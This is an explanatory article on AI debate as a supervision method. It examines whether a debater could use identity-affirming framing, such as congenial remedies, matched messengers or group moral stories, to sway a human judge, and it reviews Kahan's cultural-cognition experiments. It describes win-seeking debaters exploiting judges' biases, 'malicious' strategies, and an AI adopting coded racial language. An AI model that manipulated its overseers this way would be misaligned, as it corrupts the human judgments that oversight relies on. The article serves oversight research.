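# Identity-Affirming Framing of Evidence in AI Debate

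## AI debate and the judge's group identity

AI debate is a method for supervising AI systems on questions that their supervisors cannot answer unaided. Two systems argue for opposing answers, and a judge, either a person or a weaker AI model, decides which answer is right. The method can only work as well as its judge, and on some questions people credit evidence more readily when its conclusion fits their group's beliefs. Researchers have studied this tendency mostly in public disputes over climate change, nuclear power and guns.

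Identity-affirming framing means presenting evidence, without changing it, so that accepting it seems to fit the listener's group values. No published study appears to test this in an AI debate, so any claim about its effect there is an inference from experiments on people in other settings.

### The debate protocol

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) addresses a limit of training AI with human feedback. Someone who could never program a robot to do a backflip can still recognise a good backflip, so the robot can learn from that person's ratings. But when an answer has flaws too subtle for the person to notice, the ratings are misleading. The paper proposes adding a second AI system with an incentive to point out those flaws.

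In the simplest version of AI debate, a zero-sum game, both debaters see the question and each states an answer. They then take turns making short statements, up to a fixed limit. The judge reads the whole exchange and picks a winner by following a simple instruction, such as to choose the debater who said the most useful true thing.

Suppose the question is where to go on vacation. Alice says Alaska. Bob says Bali, which sounds warmer, and the judge leans his way. Alice replies that the judge's passport won't arrive in time for Bali. Bob answers that the expedited service takes only two weeks. If Alice has no reply, Bali wins. Each debater had a reason to raise the point most damaging to the other, so the judge did not need to know about passports beforehand, and the debaters did not need to go through everything relevant to the choice.

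The verdicts are also the training signal. Copies of one model debate each other, much as programs learned chess and Go by playing themselves, and training pushes them towards whatever wins. Because human time is expensive, Irving and colleagues expect a separate model, trained to predict human verdicts, to judge most of the debates. If human verdicts tend to favour one side on certain questions, a model that predicts them well seems likely to learn the same tendency.

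This procedure does not reward truth directly. Its link to truth is an assumption, which Irving and colleagues state as their central claim: "it is harder to lie than to refute a lie." If that holds, they hope the game will settle into an equilibrium (a state in which neither debater gains by changing strategy alone) where both "try to tell the truth in the most convincing manner possible." The proposal also has judges vote against any debater caught in a lie. *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael et al., 2023) explains that this rule and the central claim together imply that the best debaters never lie. Irving and colleagues say that whether the claim is true in a given setting is an empirical question.

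Under the original rules, debaters choose which answer to defend, and both may defend the same one, so nobody has to lie. Experimenters usually assign the sides instead, which forces one debater to argue for a wrong answer. They reason that if an honest debater (one who argues for the answer it believes, using only claims it believes) beats every liar, then a system trained to win will end up honest.

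The judge in the 2018 paper's one formal experiment was an image classifier, which has no group identity. It had to name a handwritten digit from six of its pixels. When the pixels were chosen at random, the classifier was right 59.4% of the time. When an honest debater and a lying one took turns choosing them, each having committed to a digit in advance, accuracy rose to 88.9%. The lies that still worked were concentrated on the digits 8 and 9. Irving and colleagues attribute this to a rule that let debaters reveal only nonzero pixels, so an honest debater could not point to a blank spot where an 8 would have ink. In this toy case, lying worked where the judge had a systematic blind spot and the honest debater had no move that would correct it.

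Researchers usually measure what the opponent contributes by comparing debate with consultancy, a baseline that Michael and colleagues established. In consultancy, a single adviser argues for one assigned answer, which may be right or wrong, while the judge asks questions and then decides. This represents the ordinary case where a person rates one system's output with no critic. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (Carro, Mester and colleagues, 2026) reports that debate raised human judges' accuracy from 41.3% to 57.6%, while consultancy produced no gain.

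### Identity-protective cognition

Human judges in AI debate are subject to identity-protective cognition. In *Misconceptions, Misinformation, and the Logic of Identity-Protective Cognition*, Kahan (2017) defines this as people's tendency to credit or dismiss evidence selectively, in patterns that reflect the predominant beliefs of their own cultural group. He adds that people accept misinformation more readily, and resist its correction more strongly, when it affirms their identity.

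Kahan argues in *Climate-Science Communication and the Measurement Problem* that it is rational for an individual to attend to evidence in whatever way keeps her beliefs in line with those of her peers. What one ordinary person does as a consumer or a voter is too small to affect the climate or climate policy, so getting the facts wrong puts neither her nor anyone she cares about at greater risk. But her friends and colleagues can read her position on climate change as a sign of whose side she is on, and departing from their position could seriously harm her finances and her standing. Because everyone else has the same incentive, the society as a whole fails to agree on facts that it needs.

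If this is right, skill at reasoning should not solve the problem, since people can use that skill to defend their group's position. Kahan's 2014 survey data from about 2,000 American adults fit that prediction. He tested respondents' science comprehension and asked whether the earth is warming mostly because of human activity. At an average score, a liberal Democrat had close to an 80% chance of saying yes, and a conservative Republican had under 20%. One standard deviation higher on the test, the figures were 90% and 13%, so the higher-scoring conservatives were further from the scientific consensus than the average ones.

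These are correlations, and people differ by party in many ways besides wanting to stay in good standing. The same article has a more telling result on evolution. Asked whether human beings developed from earlier species of animals, a relatively religious respondent with an average science score had about a 30% chance of answering "true", against 80% for a relatively nonreligious one. When Kahan added the words "According to the theory of evolution" to the start of the statement, the difference disappeared. The religious respondents knew what the theory holds, but under the original wording they could report that knowledge only by professing a belief that, in Kahan's account, denigrates who they are.

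Kahan and his collaborators often classify people by cultural worldview rather than political party, using two scales. The first runs from hierarchy, the view that rank and established roles should determine who has authority and resources, to egalitarianism, the view that people should share these equally. The second runs from individualism, on which people should look after themselves without collective help or interference, to communitarianism, on which society is responsible for its members' welfare. Most studies compare two of the four combinations. Hierarchical individualists tend to value commerce and industry and to doubt claims of environmental danger that would justify restricting them. Egalitarian communitarians tend to distrust commerce as a source of inequality and to believe the same claims readily.

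Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and Braman (2010), in *Cultural Cognition of Scientific Consensus*, used these groups to study how people decide who counts as an expert. They described scientists with strong academic credentials to a large, nationally representative sample of American adults, and asked whether each scientist was an expert on a disputed risk: climate change, nuclear waste disposal, or laws that let people carry concealed handguns. Every participant saw the same credentials for a given scientist, but some read that he thought the risk was high and others read that he took the opposite view.

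Participants' answers depended on whether the scientist's position matched their own group's. Hierarchical individualists were much more likely to recognise a scientist as a climate expert if he doubted the danger of climate change than if he affirmed it, and egalitarian communitarians did the reverse. This explains how both groups can sincerely believe that most experts agree with them, since each applies the word "expert" mostly to people who share its conclusion.

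The participants may simply have judged a stranger by what they already believed, without protecting any group identity. Someone already confident that the climate is warming dangerously has some reason to think less of a scientist who denies it, just as they would think less of a doctor who denied that smoking causes cancer. The experiment cannot fully separate the two explanations, because the position that offended a participant's group was usually also the one the participant thought false. To separate them, an experimenter would have to keep the evidence and its conclusion fixed and change only what accepting them seems to imply about the group.

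### When the judge belongs to a side

Most questions don't involve the judge's group identity. Nobody's standing in their group depends on what they think is the quickest way to get a passport, and for such questions the 2018 debate protocol needs only an attentive judge. Identity becomes a problem on questions where a person's position has come to signal which group they belong to.

Kahan's argument about incentives applies only partly to a debate judge. One verdict among thousands will hardly affect the judge's own life, so the judge faces little personal penalty for error, as the argument requires. The argument also relies on a social penalty for breaking with one's peers, which looks weaker here because the judge's friends will probably never see the verdict. But survey respondents also answer without an audience of friends and still divide sharply, perhaps because the habit of siding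 with their peers persists when no one is watching. Paying judges for accuracy might weaken this habit, but the size of that effect would have to be measured.

Irving and colleagues raise a version of the problem under the heading "Maybe humans believe whatever they want to hear?" They ask whether any argument from one debater will move a judge once the other has opened with a falsehood that the judge already believes. Their possible remedies include taking a majority vote of several judges, giving more weight to people who judge well, and setting aside questions that humans cannot judge with confidence. They also cite Kahan's work for the idea that instructions focusing people on knowledge rather than belief can raise scores on science tests.

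Some of these remedies look less promising for identity than for bias in general. A majority vote helps little if most of the judges come from the same group. Picking judges by cognitive ability could make matters worse on questions tied to identity, because the people who scored highest on Kahan's test were the most divided. Asking judges what the evidence shows instead of what they believe has better support, but that support comes from survey items, not from people judging debates. Irving and colleagues also expect the best debaters to learn to influence the judge's bias. They write that this helps if bias is easier to reduce than to amplify, and hurts if it isn't.

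*AI Safety Needs Social Scientists* (Irving and Askell, 2019) suggests that debate could reduce or amplify a judge's bias. A biased judge who is willing to adjust once a debater exposes the bias could end up giving unbiased verdicts, but one who readily accepts whatever reinforces the bias could end up more biased than before. The best debating strategy against the second kind of judge might be "quite malicious". Irving and Askell suspect that debate works above some threshold of judging ability and fails below it, but they admit that this is only an intuition and that they do not know which side people fall on. They list in-group bias among the reasons why people's direct answers to questions are unreliable. One of their examples of how a system could exploit human bias is an AI that learns to express policy arguments in coded racial language because it sounds more convincing.

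Irving and Askell wanted to settle the matter with experiments in which people played the debaters, since AI systems in 2019 could not yet hold a real debate in ordinary language. One proposed experiment builds on a study in which Bertrand and Mullainathan sent out about 5,000 résumés and found that employers' responses depended on whether the applicant's name sounded white or African American. The experiment would add a few steps of debate to the employer's decision. Irving and Askell think an argument against a candidate that relied on the name might seem plainly racist to a judge, and so turn at least some judges away from discrimination.

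That example favours debate, because the biased argument is ugly when said aloud. Identity-affirming framing would be harder to discredit in this way. A debater could cite only true findings and truthfully add that they fit with things the judge cares about, which a rule against lying would not prevent. Could a debater that cares only about winning use such framing to persuade a judge of a wrong answer, even when an opponent can object? And may an honest debater, whose task under the 2018 proposal is to be as convincing as the truth allows, use it to persuade a judge of a true answer that the judge would otherwise reject?

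## What identity-affirming framing is

A debater uses identity-affirming framing when it changes only what accepting the evidence for its answer seems to imply about the judge, and leaves the evidence itself unchanged. Suppose two newspaper articles report the same findings from a panel of scientists, that human activity is warming the planet and that the consequences will be severe. One article says the panel recommends stricter pollution controls, and the other says it recommends more nuclear power. Kahan showed people articles like these in an experiment described in *Cultural Cognition as a Conception of the Cultural Theory of Risk*, and he points out that the recommendation has no logical or empirical bearing on whether the planet is warming.

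A hierarchical individualist may still react differently to the two articles. If the report leads to pollution controls, believing it seems to concede the other side's claim that industry does harm and needs restraint. If it leads to nuclear power, the same person can believe it and go on admiring industry. The belief is the same in both cases, but it differs in cultural meaning, which is what holding it seems to show about a person's values and group.

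Whether a frame is identity-affirming depends on the judge. A recommendation for nuclear power that reassures a hierarchical individualist may put off an egalitarian communitarian. A frame can meet the definition even if the debater does not intend the effect or the frame does not succeed, but all of the evidence must stay the same, including the caveats and the results that point the other way. A debater that drops an awkward result because it spoils the presentation is withholding evidence, even if everything it mentions is true.

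### Information and cultural meaning

The theory behind the tactic is the "two-channel" account by Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues in *Geoengineering and the Science Communication Environment*. They contrast it with two older views of how the public thinks about risk. In the first, people weigh information in their own interest and reach sound conclusions if they get enough of it, so the remedy for disagreement is more and better information. In the second, cognitive biases make ordinary people poor judges of risk, so the remedy is to leave decisions to experts who are largely shielded from political pressure.

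Neither confusion about the science nor general biases explain why disagreement over risk follows people's values. If the cause were complicated science or poor information, Kahan argues in *Fixing the communications failure* (2010), beliefs about climate change or nuclear waste should vary at random or with education. And people with one set of values have no obvious reason to be more prone to general biases than people with another.

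The two-channel account starts instead from identity-protective cognition. On this view, a message reaches people through two channels. Channel 1 carries information about what the evidence is, how strong it is, and why it matters. Channel 2 carries cultural meaning through cues such as who is speaking, what emotions the message stirs, and what kind of story it tells. People use these cues, mostly without noticing, to judge whether someone like them could hold a position. A communicator has to succeed on both channels, and clear, accurate evidence is enough only for the first.

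Channel 2 matters little on questions that have not become tied to identity, such as the risks of power lines or the side effects of antibiotics. Kahan and colleagues call the exceptions, the questions that have become tied to identity, "pathological" and warn that spreading more sound information about them can deepen the conflict.

A single sentence can influence a judge through both channels. When a debater mentions that a study's author served in the army, a judge may learn something about the author's competence and also get a signal about which side the finding supports. If people process these signals unconsciously, a judge who explains a verdict will probably cite the evidence and leave out the signal, because the decision felt based on the evidence. If this inference from the theory is right, researchers could not find out whether framing had worked just by asking judges for their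 reasons.

### Three forms of the tactic

A congenial implication is a consequence or remedy, attached to a finding, that the judge's group would welcome. The nuclear recommendation is the standard example, and Kahan and colleagues used geoengineering (large-scale technology to offset warming) in the same way in their experiment. The technique can be used with any group. Kahan suggests that egalitarians, who tend to worry about new technologies, would dismiss evidence that nanotechnology is safe less readily if they knew it could help protect the environment as well as improve consumer goods, even though that benefit does not make it safe.

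A matched messenger is a speaker or cited expert whose values appear to match the judge's. Kahan and his collaborators tested this form on about 1,500 Americans, using arguments about the vaccine against human papillomavirus (HPV), a sexually transmitted virus that causes cervical cancer. Several American states were considering whether to make the vaccine compulsory for schoolgirls. Some participants got no information, some read balanced arguments for and against the vaccine, and some read the same arguments attributed to invented experts at major universities. The experimenters gave each expert a photograph and a list of publications, and checked beforehand what values people inferred from them. For example, one expert's books attacked "women's liberation" and another's attacked corporate America.

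Hierarchical individualists and egalitarian communitarians disagreed more when the experts took the sides participants would expect than when the arguments had no expert attached. When the experimenters swapped the experts, so that people heard the unwelcome argument from someone who seemed to share their values, the two groups disagreed much less than under the expected pairing. Kahan's 2010 article reports that polarization disappeared in this condition, while the longer account reports that the groups switched positions. The arguments were the same throughout, so the experts' apparent values made the difference. Kahan calls this a credibility heuristic, in which people attribute knowledge, honesty and shared interests to those who seem to share their values.

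Although an AI debater has no photograph, it can choose which experts to quote and which details about them to mention, and write in a style that judges associate with their own side. Judges might respond to these choices as the participants responded to the invented experts, though this is an inference.

The remaining form uses a story or moral vocabulary that the judge's group favours. The Cultural Cognition Project, the research group behind much of this work, describes a story that appeals to individualists, in which other species crash when they reach the limits of their environment but human beings invent their way past them. A debater can present climate change as the latest such limit, so that believing in it fits a story about ingenuity instead of condemning industry. A change of vocabulary can have a similar effect on a smaller scale. Someone reporting that a river is polluted can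 speak of fairness to the people downstream, or of the duty to hand on the land in good order, without changing the measurements.

The forms overlap in practice. The Cultural Cognition Project notes that the ingenuity story is also the cultural meaning of nuclear power and geoengineering, so a study that offers either remedy offers the story too. If participants respond, the study cannot show whether they liked the remedy or the story.

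### Tactics that resemble it

Identity-affirming framing differs from the best-known kind of framing in political science and psychology, which states one fact in two equivalent ways. A surgeon, for example, can say that 90% of patients survive an operation or that 10% die. Researchers call these equivalence frames, and people often react to them differently. *Equivalency Framing of Problems and Policy Solutions*, by Sahn, Stoker and Lerman, examines whether people worry more about a social problem when they hear how common it is in one form instead of a logically equivalent one. The surgeon has to choose some wording for the evidence, and the choice may affect patients of any political outlook. Identity-affirming framing can leave the evidence word for word the same and, if it works, affects only people for whom the surrounding material has the right meaning.

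Identity-affirming framing is closer to what *Equivalence and emphasis frames* calls an emphasis frame, which directs attention to a different aspect of the same issue. But a speaker can change emphasis without involving anyone's identity, for example by discussing the cost of a drug instead of its side effects. A change of emphasis can also replace one body of evidence with another, which the definition of identity-affirming framing rules out.

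Flattery praises the judge without changing what accepting the evidence means to him. A debater that compliments the judge's careful questions may put him in a good mood, but believing a climate report still has the same cultural meaning. Flattery can easily become identity-affirming framing, though. "Practical people like you will see the point of this finding" flatters the judge and also ties the finding to a kind of person he wants to be.

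Identity-affirming framing is most useful when a debater has to defend an answer that the judge's group dislikes and needs to make it easier to accept. In what AI researchers call sycophancy, by contrast, an adviser works out which answer the judge prefers and defends that one.

A party cue is information about which position a political party takes. *Physiological Responses and Partisan Bias* summarises experiments in which people's opinions of a policy changed once they learned which parties supported it, regardless of what the policy contained. Something similar happens outside party politics. Binning, Brick and colleagues note in *Going Along Versus Getting It Right* that people often conform to their own group's opinion even when the evidence suggests the group is misinformed. A cue of this kind gives the judge a reason to decide without looking at the evidence, whereas a matched messenger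 presents evidence and affects how willing the judge is to consider it. A debater uses a cue if it merely names an admired figure who agrees with its answer, and a matched messenger if it quotes that figure explaining a study.

The most closely related technique is self-affirmation, and Kahan presents identity-affirming framing as an extension of it. In a self-affirmation experiment, participants might write a short essay about their best qualities or learn that they did well on a test, and then read something that challenges their group's beliefs. The idea is that people who have just had their self-worth confirmed feel less threatened and so think more openly. The exercise can be about anything, such as a person's kindness or musical talent, and is separate from the evidence. Identity-affirming framing is meant to produce the same openness through the way the evidence is presented. The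 two may not work equally well, so self-affirmation experiments, whether they succeed or fail, are only weak evidence about whether the framing works.

### Would the evidence read the same without the frame?

One way to tell whether something is a frame or evidence is to remove it and ask whether the remaining evidence would read the same to someone with no stake in the question. Without the nuclear recommendation, the climate report's findings about temperature and its causes would have the same support. Kahan and colleagues raise a small complication about their own experiment. When independent experts propose a response to a study's findings, a reasonable reader may take that as a sign that the findings are sound. But experts who call for stricter pollution controls give the same sign, so the choice between the two remedies adds no evidence either way.

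Suppose a debater arguing about whether a vaccine works presents the trial as a story about parents who protect their own families without waiting for the government. If the debater reports the data completely, the story is only a frame. But if the vaccine worked well only where most of the neighbourhood took it, and the debater left this out because it doesn't suit a story about self-reliance, the debater has altered the evidence. Removing the story would not restore the missing result, which changes what the trial shows. The appeal to identity also helps to hide the omission.

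Details about a messenger can be evidence as well as an appeal to identity. For example, a judge from a ranching family might have to decide whether wolves kill fewer cattle than ranchers believe. The debater cites a study that found they do and adds that its lead author raises cattle. This detail doesn't change the study's numbers, but someone who raises cattle has little reason to play down the damage wolves do, so it should make any reader slightly more confident that the author did not bias the results. It also signals to the judge that people like him can accept the finding, so the test rightly gives a mixed answer here.

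Sometimes a congenial implication is itself evidence. For example, a debater might argue that runoff from cattle farms is killing the fish in a river, before a judge who owns land and dislikes regulation. The debater reports that farmers in the next valley fenced off their stream banks without a government order, and that the fish came back. The judge would welcome this remedy, but the report is also evidence. If keeping cattle away from the water brought the fish back, runoff was probably the cause there and may well be the cause here. Only the remark about the government is a frame, because leaving out the rest of the report would weaken the case for every reader.

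So the same sentence can be a frame on one question and evidence on another. The claim that nuclear power could replace coal is irrelevant to whether the planet is warming, but it is one of the main things the judge needs to know when the question is how a country should cut its emissions.

### Removing a discount and adding a push

Kahan describes the purpose of these techniques in two ways. His 2010 article contrasts them with advertising because they aim to get people to consider the best evidence with an open mind, not to bring them to a particular conclusion. Kahan and colleagues likewise measure success by whether opposing groups respond more alike to the same evidence. But Kahan's longer account advises showing people a solution that affirms their culture, because then "they are disposed to believe there really is a problem in need of solving." Someone so disposed could be starting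 to give the evidence its due, or could equally believe in the problem because he likes the solution.

A simple model helps to separate these. It is an illustration made up for this purpose, and no experiment has measured its quantities in a debate:

log posterior odds = log prior odds + w × log likelihood ratio + b

The odds of an answer are the probability that it is right divided by the probability that it is wrong, so odds of 1 mean 50% and odds of 4 mean 80%. The prior odds are the judge's odds before the debate, and the posterior odds are the judge's odds after it. The likelihood ratio is the strength of the evidence. A ratio of 4 means that the evidence is four times as likely to turn up if the answer is right as if it is wrong. The weight w is how much of that strength the judge credits. A judge with w = 1 counts the evidence at its full strength, and one with w = 0 ignores it. The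 term b is a push towards the answer that doesn't depend on the evidence.

Suppose a judge starts at even odds and a single debater presents evidence with a ratio of 4. If w = 1 and b = 0, the judge ends at 80%. If the answer offends the judge's group and w falls to 0.25, the odds rise only by a factor of 4^0.25, about 1.41, and the judge ends at 59%. If a frame makes the answer less threatening and raises w to 0.75, it removes most of this discount, and the judge ends at 74%, closer to the 80% that the evidence supports.

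A push moves a judge even when the evidence is worthless. If the evidence has a ratio of 1, w makes no difference, and a judge who started at 50% should stay there. A push that doubles the odds takes him to 67%, which makes him fairly confident of an answer he has no evidence for.

The table shows the judge's final probability that the debater's answer is right, always starting from even odds. The last column is for evidence that counts against the answer as strongly as a ratio of 4 counts for it.

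| Judge | Evidence for (ratio 4) | No evidence (ratio 1) | Evidence against (ratio 1/4) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gives the evidence its due (w = 1, b = 0) | 80% | 50% | 20% |
| Discounts it, no frame (w = 0.25, b = 0) | 59% | 50% | 41% |
| Frame removes most of the discount (w = 0.75, b = 0) | 74% | 50% | 26% |
| Frame adds a push that doubles the odds (w = 0.25) | 74% | 67% | 59% |

When the evidence favours the answer, both frames produce the same 74%. When it goes against the answer, the judge who has stopped discounting the evidence rightly becomes more doubtful, while the judge who got a push ends up believing something the evidence contradicts. So only the push can help a debater whose evidence is bad.

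Someone who sees only one verdict on good evidence can't tell which of these happened, partly because a judge in AI debate picks a winner and need not report a probability. From even odds, the discounting judge at 59% and the framed judges at 74% would all choose the same answer. Framing changes the winner only if the judge starts out leaning far enough against the answer. For example, a judge who starts at a one in three chance that the answer is right and discounts good evidence at w = 0.25 reaches 41% and votes against the answer. With either frame from the table, he reaches 59% and votes for it.

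The model leaves out at least one case, where a frame raises w above 1 and the judge gives the evidence more weight than it warrants. With w = 1.5, the same evidence would take him from 50% to 89%. Such a frame would do nothing without evidence, so it wouldn't be a push in the model's sense, but it wouldn't make him open-minded either. An observer needs an independent estimate of the evidence's strength to tell whether a frame has gone too far, and on disputed questions people may disagree about that estimate too.

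A single verdict can't show whether the frame removes a discount on the evidence or adds a push toward the conclusion, but many verdicts could. An experimenter could give comparable judges strong, worthless and contrary evidence, each with and without the frame. If the frame removes a discount, judges will respond more sharply to differences in the strength of the evidence, and the frame will have no effect when the evidence is worthless. If it adds a push, it will raise their odds on the conclusion by the same factor, whatever the evidence. An experiment that shows all participants a single article whose findings all point one way cannot make this comparison.

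## Experiments that paired the same evidence with a congenial implication

Researchers can test whether a congenial implication changes how people treat evidence by giving everyone the same findings and randomly assigning the remedy that comes with them. Kahan and his collaborators ran two experiments of this kind on climate change, and two psychologists ran similar ones on climate change and crime. Participants read short texts alone and answered survey questions. They did not judge a debate or have anyone argue back.

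### Pollution controls or nuclear power

*The Second National Risk and Culture Study* (Kahan, Gastil and colleagues, 2007) drew on surveys and experiments with about 5,000 Americans. An experiment in the study used two climate articles, one recommending pollution controls and the other nuclear power. *Cultural Cognition and Risk Communication*, a set of slides by Kahan, Braman and colleagues, reproduces the nuclear version. In it, a panel announces "irrefutable proof" of warming, blames fossil fuels, and predicts drought, rising seas and stronger storms. The panel recommends building up commercial nuclear power and repealing regulations that discourage investment in it. This remedy gave individualists both a technology and a smaller role for government to like.

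In the experiment, 750 people, including a control group that saw neither recommendation, rated the risk of global warming on a six-point scale. The chart in the slides appears to put individualists' average at 4.52 in the control group, 4.30 with the pollution article and 4.54 with the nuclear article. Communitarians were more worried throughout, but their average appears to have dropped from 5.08 with the pollution article to 4.76 with the nuclear one. On these figures, the gap between the groups was about 0.8 points with the pollution article and 0.2 with the nuclear one.

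According to the Cultural Cognition Project, people with individualistic and hierarchic worldviews became less willing to credit the information when the remedy was pollution controls, and more willing when it was nuclear power. Compared with a control group that saw neither recommendation, however, individualists who read about pollution controls were less worried, while those who read about nuclear power were hardly more worried. The nuclear article therefore mostly avoided the drop in worry that the pollution article caused, rather than winning people over.

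Two features of the design mean that ordinary reasoning could explain some of the results. First, the panel that reported the findings also proposed the remedy, so an individualist who suspects climate scientists of wanting to control industry has more reason to doubt a panel that recommends control than one that recommends deregulation. Second, the question was about risk, and someone who learns that nuclear power could replace fossil fuels may sensibly conclude that the danger is smaller. This might explain part of the drop among communitarians.

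### The geoengineering experiment

In 2010 Kahan predicted that individualists would look more favourably on climate evidence if they knew that nuclear power and geoengineering were among the possible responses. He and his colleagues tested this prediction for geoengineering in summer 2011, in an online survey of 1,500 adults in the United States and 1,500 in England. This time they had different people report the evidence and propose the remedy.

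Every participant read the same excerpt, which the researchers had put together from two real papers and presented as coming from a journal called *Nature Science*. According to the excerpt, carbon dioxide leaves the atmosphere more slowly than scientists had thought, so even capping its concentration at 450 to 600 parts per million would not prevent coastal flooding and long droughts inland. The excerpt did not recommend any policy.

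Before the excerpt, each participant read one of three news stories, chosen at random:

- In the pollution story, members of an invented scientific academy responded to the findings by calling for a ceiling on carbon dioxide even lower than 450 parts per million. The pictures showed smokestacks and women from India under a banner about saving the climate.
- In the geoengineering story, members of the same academy called for more investment in geoengineering as a more effective alternative to stricter limits. The pictures showed machines that remove carbon from the air and a vessel spraying clouds to make them more reflective.
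- In the control story, a town made property developers post bonds to pay for traffic lights.

Both climate stories told readers that the excerpt's authors worked at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology and had no connection with the academy.

Participants then judged how convincing the excerpt was, whether its authors were biased, whether computer models like theirs were unreliable, and whether policymakers should wait for more studies. Kahan and colleagues combined these four answers into one rating of the excerpt, measured in standard deviations. They combined four other answers, about whether the planet is warming, why, and how dangerous that is, into a separate measure of concern about climate change. They dropped 171 people who finished in under six minutes, which left 2,829.

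The stories made almost no difference to the average rating of the excerpt, which was 0.06 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the control story (p = 0.18). The p-value is the probability of seeing a difference at least this large if the story had no effect, and researchers usually want it below 0.05. However, participants with different worldviews responded in opposite directions. Hierarchical individualists rated the excerpt 0.17 higher after the geoengineering story than after the pollution story (p = 0.03), and egalitarian communitarians rated it 0.20 lower (p = 0.01).

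The table uses the working paper's regression coefficients to estimate the ratings that strongly committed members of each group would give the excerpt after each story. It covers a person one standard deviation towards hierarchy and individualism on the two worldview scales, and a person equally far towards egalitarianism and communitarianism. Zero is roughly an average participant's rating, and the calculation treats each worldview scale as having a standard deviation of one.

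| Story read first | Hierarchical individualist | Egalitarian communitarian | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pollution limits | −0.84 | +0.88 | 1.72 |
| Traffic lights (control) | −0.73 | +0.67 | 1.40 |
| Geoengineering | −0.58 | +0.62 | 1.20 |

The gap is about 30% smaller after the geoengineering story than after the pollution story. It is also a little smaller than after the control story, but Kahan and colleagues describe the geoengineering and control groups as comparably divided, and claim a reduction in polarization only relative to the pollution story.

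*Geoengineering and Climate Change Polarization* (Kahan, Jenkins-Smith and colleagues, 2015) states in its abstract that polarization "is offset" by making citizens aware of geoengineering. The Cultural Cognition Project reported on its website that the geoengineering group was the least polarized of the three. A reader could easily conclude that hearing about geoengineering brings people closer together than hearing about no remedy, but the working paper's analysis does not establish that.

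The stories had less effect on what people believed about the climate. The gap in climate concern between the worldview groups did not differ significantly across stories. Average concern was 0.13 standard deviations higher after the geoengineering story than after the control story (p < 0.01). The increase is small, but it counts against a common worry that discussing a technical fix makes people complacent.

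Americans were much more divided than the English to begin with, and the pollution and geoengineering stories differed more in their effects on Americans. Only the Americans were more polarized after the pollution story than after the control story. This fits the idea that framing matters most where people's answers to a question already signal which group they belong to, though two countries are too few to establish it.

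### Persuading one judge

Kahan and colleagues count the experiment as a success because the groups moved closer together. A debater is trying to win a particular verdict from one judge, so the gap between groups doesn't matter to it.

Because the average did not change, a debater who knows nothing about the judge gains nothing by choosing geoengineering over pollution limits. If the debater is defending the excerpt and the judge belongs to one of the two groups, choosing geoengineering gains 0.17 with a hierarchical individualist and loses 0.20 with an egalitarian communitarian. It is therefore the better choice when the judge has more than a 54% chance of being a hierarchical individualist. A fairly weak guess about the judge's worldview is enough to make the tactic worth trying, but the gain is small unless the guess is good.

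Even a correct guess has little effect. If hierarchical individualists differ among themselves about as much as participants in the experiment did, and their rating of the excerpt determines their verdict, a shift of 0.17 changes at most about 7 verdicts in 100. It changes that many only if the group is evenly split beforehand. The 0.17 estimate is also imprecise. Its 95% confidence interval runs from about 0.01 to 0.33, so the true effect could be close to zero or about twice the reported size.

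The effect on the verdict could be smaller still, because a judge usually has to decide a question, not just rate a piece of evidence. In the experiment, the frame changed how people rated one scientific excerpt but left the gap in their beliefs about climate change much the same. Kahan and colleagues did not expect a single piece of evidence to change strongly held beliefs. A debate about whether one study is sound might therefore be more open to this tactic than a debate about whether the climate is in danger. But a debate can contain many pieces of evidence, and no experiment here shows whether small effects on each would add up.

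It isn't clear that a debater does better by offering a congenial remedy than by offering none. In the 2007 experiment, individualists who read the nuclear article rated the risk about the same as those in the control group. The table shows hierarchical individualists 0.15 above the control after the geoengineering story, which may be a real gain, but Kahan and colleagues do not test it. The vaccine experiment with the invented experts points the same way, although it used a matched messenger instead of a remedy. In the slides, 61% of hierarchical individualists who read no arguments agreed that the HPV vaccine was safe. Balanced arguments without named experts reduced this to 56%, and the same arguments from the expected experts reduced it to 47%. When an expert who seemed to share their values defended the vaccine, the figure was 61% again, so the sympathetic expert prevented a loss but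 did not raise agreement above the level among people who had read nothing.

Kahan and colleagues argue that in the real world "there is no 'control condition'", because people hear about climate science while they are already discussing what to do about it. Kahan adds that individualists resist the evidence because they have come to assume that limits on industry are the main solution. On this view, a judge who is told of no remedy still has the unwelcome one in mind. That seems right for public arguments over climate change, but less obviously so for AI debate, where the question might be narrow and the judge might have no remedy in mind until a debater supplies one. A debater could even mention pollution limits to get the judge to reject the excerpt, since in both experiments the unwelcome remedy appears to have made individualists more sceptical than the control group.

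Egalitarian communitarians, for whom pollution limits are the congenial implication, rated the excerpt 0.21 higher after the pollution story than after the control story. This is the largest departure from the control in the table, and it occurred among people who were already inclined to agree. A debater gains nothing by making a judge more certain of an answer the judge would have chosen anyway. However, the pollution story could still mislead such a judge into accepting a weak excerpt because it seemed to support a cause he favoured.

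Because everyone read the same excerpt, the experiment doesn't show whether either group's judgment improved. The framing may have stopped readers from unfairly discounting the evidence or led them to give it too much weight.

It also cannot separate the effect of the remedy from the effects of the story of human ingenuity and the pictures that went with it. Neither experiment included a version that kept the remedy fixed and changed only the moral vocabulary, for example by describing the same findings in terms of duty instead of fairness. The results are therefore weak evidence that rewording alone would persuade anyone.

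### Solution aversion

Campbell and Kay (2014) found a similar effect in *Solution Aversion*. They started from a different idea, that people often deny a problem because they dislike the solutions that usually go with it, and tested it in four studies. As Campbell put it in Duke University's *Duke study sheds light on why conservatives, liberals disagree so vehemently* (2014), "The cure can be more immediately threatening than the problem."

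Part of the evidence is correlational. Compared with Democrats, Republicans expected the proposed solutions to climate change to do more harm to the economy, and people who expected more harm were more sceptical about climate change. This fits solution aversion, but the causation could run the other way, because someone who already thinks climate change is a hoax will naturally think that spending money on it is a waste.

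The experiments address that problem by randomly assigning the solution. Republicans and Democrats read a statement about warming from the Intergovernmental Panel on Climate Change, the United Nations body that assesses climate science, along with a solution based on either the free market or government regulation. Among Republicans, 55% agreed with the climate science when the solution was based on the free market, compared with 22% when it was based on regulation.

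This effect is far larger than the one in the geoengineering experiment. If agreement depends on a normally distributed underlying attitude, moving from 22% to 55% takes a shift of about 0.9 standard deviations, five times the 0.17 that Kahan and colleagues found. The comparison is rough because the experiments asked different questions of differently defined groups, but a debater who planned around the larger number would still be expecting far more than the bigger, two-country experiment supports. The two percentages also compare a welcome solution with an unwelcome one, so they do not show how many Republicans would have agreed without reading about any solution.

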